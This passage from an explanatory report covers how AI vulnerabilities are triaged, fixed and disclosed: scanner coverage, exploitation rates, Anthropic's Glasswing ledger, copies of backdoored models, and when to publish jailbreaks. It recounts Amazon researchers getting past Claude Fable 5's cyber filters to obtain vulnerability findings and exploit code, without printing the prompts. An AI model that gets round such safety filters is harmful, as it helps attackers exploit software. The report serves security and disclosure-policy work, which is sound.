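Many machine learning tools are unlikely to qualify before someone attacks them, so their records may lack the product information that a company's scanner needs to find the vulnerable software. For example, a company could have a vulnerable model converter on its network and get no warning, even though the vulnerability has a CVE ID.

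Vulnerability scanners already cover AI tools unevenly. Expel, a security company that monitors its customers' systems, checked whether three major scanners could detect the vulnerabilities it considered most important in ten AI tools. Coverage was 100% for Langflow and Ollama, but 33% for Flowise and 22% for Hugging Face's software. Expel did not examine whether NIST's decision contributed to the gaps. Whatever the cause, a company that uses these tools should follow the projects' own security advisories as well as its scanner's results.

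### Severity scores and decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree, whereas CVSS combines several ratings into one number. The user answers a series of questions, and the answers determine how quickly to act. Suppliers deciding which patch to write first use a different tree from organisations deciding which one to install.

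CISA's version bases priority on whether attackers are using the vulnerability, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. CISA publishes its assessments of some of these factors. For example, its entry for a curl vulnerability, reproduced by GCVE (2026), lists the attack as automatable and its technical impact as partial. Each organisation has to judge the importance of its own systems.

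The table shows how the company with the customer-service assistant might rank three invented vulnerabilities using a simplified tree.

| Vulnerability | CVSS score | Known attacks? | Can outsiders reach it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server on a closed internal network | 9.8 | No | No | Fix in the next regular update |
| Model converter on an engineer's laptop | 8.8 | Public demonstration only | Only through a downloaded file | Fix this week; convert no new models until then |
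| Gateway on the open internet | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | Fix today |

Sorting by score alone would put the gateway last. CVSS has optional metrics that account for attacks and the user's own system, but public records usually give only the base score. A decision tree also makes disagreements easier to settle, because people can see which answer they dispute. But hundreds of vulnerabilities may end up with the same decision, and a score can then help to order them.

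Both methods depend on accurate answers, and AI tools tend to exaggerate severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared how Anthropic's Claude and the software's maintainers rated the same vulnerabilities. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Galinkin told the forum that models may do better if they judge each part of CVSS separately against set criteria rather than choosing a score directly.

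Some projects don't use CVSS. Curl's maintainers instead choose one of four severity levels, from low to critical (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

### How many AI vulnerabilities attackers use

Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, counted 6,086 AI-related CVEs for TrendAI, the part of Trend Micro that runs Pwn2Own. Expel and VulnCheck measured something different, estimating how many vulnerabilities attackers use. VulnCheck's figure for software in general is about 1.4%, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

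| Source | What it covers | What counts as exploitation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025 | Not measured | 6,086 CVEs |
| Expel | More than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI suppliers | Reported attacks, but also public demonstrations and predictions | 4.2% |
| VulnCheck's general figure | Vulnerabilities in all kinds of software | Use by attackers | About 1.4% |
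| VulnCheck's review of Anthropic | 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic | Use by attackers | 2 CVEs, or 0.45% |

Just over half of the 6,086 CVEs in the TrendAI count involve graphics chips and other AI hardware, including Nvidia's drivers. This broad scope helps explain why AI makes up 3.3% of all CVEs from 2021 to 2025 in the TrendAI figures, but only 1.57% in Maugeri's study of roughly the same period.

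The count also depends on where people look for vulnerabilities. It rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google audited its machine learning library TensorFlow.

The evidence behind Expel's 4.2% includes published code that demonstrates an attack, and scores from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. A vulnerability can have both without anyone having used it in an attack, so the figure does not show that attackers are three times as likely to exploit AI vulnerabilities as other vulnerabilities.

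The true rates could be higher than any of these figures, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had less time to use recent vulnerabilities. A low average is also no reason to delay a particular fix. For example, in March 2026 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, and anyone running an affected version needed to update.

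### What Anthropic's ledger can measure

Anthropic searches open-source software for vulnerabilities as part of Project Glasswing, and keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reviewed the version of 2 November 2026, which had 7,349 entries. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 more had been reported, 193 had not yet been reported, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

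Garrity concluded that the project was overwhelming maintainers. In about two months, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings to its total and only 15 fixes to its ledger. But the total of 37,966 includes every possible vulnerability the models suggested, before anyone checked it, so it is a poor basis for a repair rate. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the 217 vulnerabilities are among the 629 that Anthropic counts as patched, which make up 12% of those reported.

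Garrity also treated the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same vulnerabilities first. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore reflect Anthropic's record-keeping more than overlap with other people's work, and removing them helped make some of Anthropic's November totals lower than October's. Garrity's September review provides better evidence of overlap, since it identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

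His criticism of the accuracy figure is stronger. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if the maintainers already knew about it or are unlikely to fix it. By contrast, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, rated six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. At 45 minutes per report, triaging the 25 assessed reports would have taken about three hours for each vulnerability found.

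VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to Anthropic's new scanning service, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Projects must opt in, so maintainers can at least decide whether they have time for the results.

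More checking before reporting may lead to more fixes. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. The comparison is weak evidence, because a small service can choose responsive projects. Both critics also have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen's search is his own service.

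| Measure | Anthropic's result | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 | Whether they are real |
| Findings confirmed by outside firms | 94.2% of 6,376 | Whether they were new or worth fixing |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 5,087 | How much work they caused |
| Vulnerabilities with a released fix | 629 | Whether users installed the fix |
| CVEs that attackers used | 2 of 442 | Why attackers didn't use the rest |

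Released fixes are the best of these measures, but they reduce risk only when people install them. The low number of attacks could mean that most vulnerabilities were unimportant, or that users were protected in time. The public figures leave out vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, found and fixed in their own products.

A programme could show its effect more clearly by publishing the share of serious vulnerabilities fixed before the deadline, the share of users running a fixed version a month later, and the hours maintainers spent on each fix. It would still need a comparison, because maintainers or other researchers might have found the same vulnerabilities anyway. If more projects apply to Anthropic's scanning service than it can scan at once, Anthropic could choose the order at random and compare attacks on the projects it scans first with attacks on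 those still waiting.

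## Fixing the flaw and deciding what to publish

After triage confirms a flaw, someone has to remove it or limit the harm, and the finder has to decide how much to tell the public. Both are harder for models than for software, partly because a model may have many copies, and many models derived from it, that nobody has listed.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | Who must act | How to check that it worked | What remains exposed |
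|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a library | Maintainers write the fix; users install it | Repeat the attack and variations on it, using default settings | Old versions; projects that copied the code |
| Remove a model from a hub | The hub's staff; anyone who loaded the model | Search this hub and others for the file's checksum | Downloaded and converted copies; machines already compromised |
| Retrain the model | The developer; anyone who runs the weights | Repeat the attack many times; compare accuracy before and after | Old weights and their descendants; attacks the training didn't cover |
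| Filter inputs and outputs | Whoever runs the model | Try reworded attacks and harmless requests | Attacks that the filter misses; copies running without it |

A patch can stop the reported attack but miss a similar one. SGLang, one of the inference servers with the copied pickle flaw, has a restricted pickle reader with a list of forbidden functions. CERT/CC found that the list was incomplete, so an attacker with no account could still run commands by sending a crafted adapter. CERT/CC also noted that a setting for exchanging data through pickle was on by default, so someone who retested SGLang only with that setting off would have learned little about most users' risk.

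Retraining is expensive and often only partly effective. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a competition to make image classifiers resist subtly altered pictures. The winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. A defence can also make a different attack easier. For example, training a classifier to detect disguised tanks might make it more likely to report tanks that aren't there.

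The brief also recounts how OpenAI found a problem with GPT-3's training data and decided that it did not justify retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Fine-tuning a finished model often costs much less, but nobody can yet be certain that it has completely removed a backdoor.

A filter is usually the quickest fix, but it protects only the service it is attached to. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

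### Old versions and surviving copies

Users benefit from a patched library only when they install it. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined 52 language model projects and found proposed code changes about vulnerabilities in only nine. Some of the other projects may have upgraded without mentioning security. Of 100 such proposed changes, 79 upgraded a dependency. The study also found that 28% of fixed package versions came out after the vulnerability was public, with a median delay of 25 days.

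AI coding tools can bring back old library versions with known vulnerabilities. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) tested ten models and found that they often specified such versions. The median lag was between 9 and 31 months, depending on the model. At least nine of the ten repeatedly chose the same vulnerable version of requests, a popular Python package, probably because older versions appear more often in training data. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem, so a project should have a separate tool check the versions before installing them.

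Upgrading the original library does not fix a project that copied the vulnerable code into its own files. If the copy has no CVE ID, a scanner also has no entry to match it against. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* calls such flaws "shadow vulnerabilities". *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) warns that references to a model may also remain in configuration files and tests long after a project has stopped using it.

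Takedowns have a similar weakness. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, and found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions, about 2.4 for each original. Most of the people who compressed the models had not made the originals, and the copies spread across separate accounts, file formats and registries such as Ollama, so removing an original left its copies in place.

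Copies of a malicious or backdoored model could easily appear before anyone noticed the problem, because some accounts convert models semi-automatically or on request. Such a model might still spread less, since few people would knowingly copy it. Conversion changes the file's checksum, so a search for identical files would miss the converted copies. However, three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions, so a hub could reach a large share of the copies by contacting the busiest converters directly.

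### Where 16,977 flagged models went

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, from October 2026, is the largest study of this spread. It began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged as of January 2026. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names, looked for the models in applications hosted as Hugging Face Spaces, and used Hugging Face's labels to find other models fine-tuned from them.

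| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four of these had switched to safetensors, while the rest kept the older pickle-based format. Saving a fine-tuned model normally writes a new file, so the descendants that kept the older format didn't necessarily contain the same dangerous instructions. A backdoor in the weights would be more likely to carry over.

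The researchers also studied how 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories used flagged models. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the model's checksum or origin. In 533 places, the code loaded a model flagged for unsafe deserialisation in a way the researchers considered vulnerable. Of these, 272 used functions that offered no protection, and 261 left out or turned off a protection that was available. Some of the 261 may be safer than they look, because recent versions of PyTorch restrict pickle files by default.

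The 5,040 repositories are best treated as projects to check. A reference in code doesn't prove that the program loads the model, and the most referenced model was one that Hugging Face uses for testing. Some of the flags may be false alarms. But the search also missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running, so the true number of projects using these models is probably higher.

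### What an inventory can trace

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and other parts in an AI system. If a company's list gives the exact name and version of each model, its staff can quickly check whether a public warning applies to any of those models. The list is less useful when the warning concerns something used to build a model, such as a dataset or a parent model.

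In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The lists scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness.

| Information | Share of lists that included it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to source code | 59% |
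| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

Some of the gaps may come from the software that generated the lists. The software left the intended-use field empty in every list, although some developers publish that information. Even so, if someone discovered a poisoned dataset, no one could tell from most of these lists whether a model was trained on it.

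Parent models are hard to trace for the same reason. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but doesn't require it or check the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research showing that more than 60% of models on the site name no parent. The October study relied on these labels, so its count of 419 descendants is probably well below the real number.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares two models' weights for signs that the models are related. It reads only 100–300 MB of a model that might take up 15 GB, sampling the same positions in both models. In a test on 15 models whose developers had documented their origins, it identified all 13 parents that were in the test set and made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. The test was too small to show how many false matches the tool would make across millions of models, and someone could disguise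 a model to avoid a match. The tool also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers, because the two models' weights need not resemble each other.

Even a complete inventory is of limited use without public warnings to check it against. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) points out that the CVE Program has traditionally left out backdoored models and poisoned datasets. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* proposes machine-readable vulnerability records for models, which hubs could pass on to descendants, though someone would still need to test each descendant. Meanwhile, a company can record each model's source and checksum when downloading it, which is much easier than working them out later.

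### Three tests of the deadline

Publishing on a deadline makes sense if the deadline pushes the supplier to produce a fix and users can then protect themselves. These conditions hold to different degrees for a library flaw, a jailbreak that works on many models, and a backdoor in a widely copied model.

A deadline often works for libraries, as Project Zero's record suggests, but some maintainers don't respond. The security firm Antiproof reported three vulnerabilities to SGLang's maintainers on 10 March 2026, according to the firm's *Three RCEs in SGLang*. Ten weeks later, the maintainers had neither replied nor released a patch, and CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). In July, CERT/CC published another SGLang notice, and again there was no patch or response.

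Publication still helped SGLang's users. The notice in May explained that an attack required network access to the server and worked only if a feature for generating images and other media was turned on. Users could turn the feature off or block outside connections without waiting for the maintainers to fix the flaw.

A deadline puts less pressure on a developer when the flaw is a jailbreak. Publishing a prompt that still works could help people cause serious harm, and developers know that a responsible finder will hesitate to do it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give an example from October 2025 in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

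If a developer fixes a hosted model, its users are protected without having to install anything, whereas software users usually have to install an update. But when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the first company may fix it months before the last. People who have downloaded an open-weight model may never replace it.

A deadline may persuade the original developer of a backdoored model to release clean weights, but it doesn't affect people who run copies without knowing where they came from. Waiting also leaves users exposed to whoever planted the backdoor, who already knows the trigger. The finder should therefore tell the developer and the hubs immediately, and publish the names and checksums of affected files as soon as users have an alternative. Deciding whether to publish the trigger is harder.

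### The argument for working demonstrations

Lohn and Hoffman argue that people who defend machine learning systems need working demonstrations of attacks more than other defenders do. A company can usually tell whether it has a software vulnerability by checking the program's version number. But two companies may have fine-tuned the same model differently, so an attack may work on one company's version and fail on the other's, and the surest way for a company to find out whether its own version is vulnerable is to try the attack.

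They also argue that publishing these demonstrations is less dangerous than publishing ordinary attack code. In 2022, attacks on models often failed outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image classifier might stop working when the light or the camera angle changed. If developers can't fully fix a model, a demonstration helps its users decide how much risk to accept.

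The first part of the argument still holds. If the company with the customer-service assistant had fine-tuned a model that turned out to have a backdoor, it would need the trigger to test its own version. It could also use the trigger to filter incoming messages, although variations of the trigger might get through.

The claim about safety no longer holds up well, because a jailbreak is often just text that anyone can copy into a chat window, and it doesn't depend on lighting or camera angle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. This weakens the case for secrecy a little, since determined attackers can find their own. But a ready-made prompt would still help people who lack the skill or patience to do that. Withholding it makes most sense when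 the likely harm is severe and no full fix exists.

A demonstration can also be harmless. The finder of a jailbreak could publish a version that makes the model break a trivial rule, as long as nobody could easily adapt it to a dangerous request. For a backdoor, the finder could give the trigger to companies that can show they run the model.

### Publishing part of a finding

In a staged release, the finder first names the affected products and explains how to reduce the risk, then publishes the details once most users are protected. Wiz did something similar with Triton, explaining the chain of weaknesses but withholding the final step. If nobody can fully fix a flaw, there may be no obvious time to publish the details, so the finder should set a date to review the decision to withhold them.

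Developers can also share details privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement for sharing such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the group to publish how much its members use the agreement. Private sharing can alert several large developers to a jailbreak at once, but it won't reach smaller companies outside the group or people running their own copies of a model.

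Finders can instead publish the general class of flaw without the method. This alerts users and policymakers to the problem, but outsiders can't check the claim, and developers who were not told privately may not know what to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a reasonable compromise in which non-disclosure agreements would cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw.

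Existing agreements are often stricter. Researchers in Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons agree not to reveal jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they are fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber security jailbreaks has no such agreement. Researchers can report the same jailbreak to other companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

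### Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

That newer programme followed a dispute over a single jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers got around the filters with prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026), citing Reuters, said officials feared adversaries could use the jailbreak to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

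According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then examined the evidence privately with Amazon and the government, and trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's public account explained what the jailbreak had achieved but left out the prompts.

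Private sharing led to a fix in less than three weeks without making the prompts public. But the new filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a reworded attack might succeed more often.

Withholding the prompts also made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the suspension was justified. Anthropic said several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, although it reported that government testers also considered its safeguards very strong.

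Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The proposed rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. An agreed rating might have given officials a reason to wait for the test results before restricting the model, particularly if someone other than the model's developer had done the scoring.
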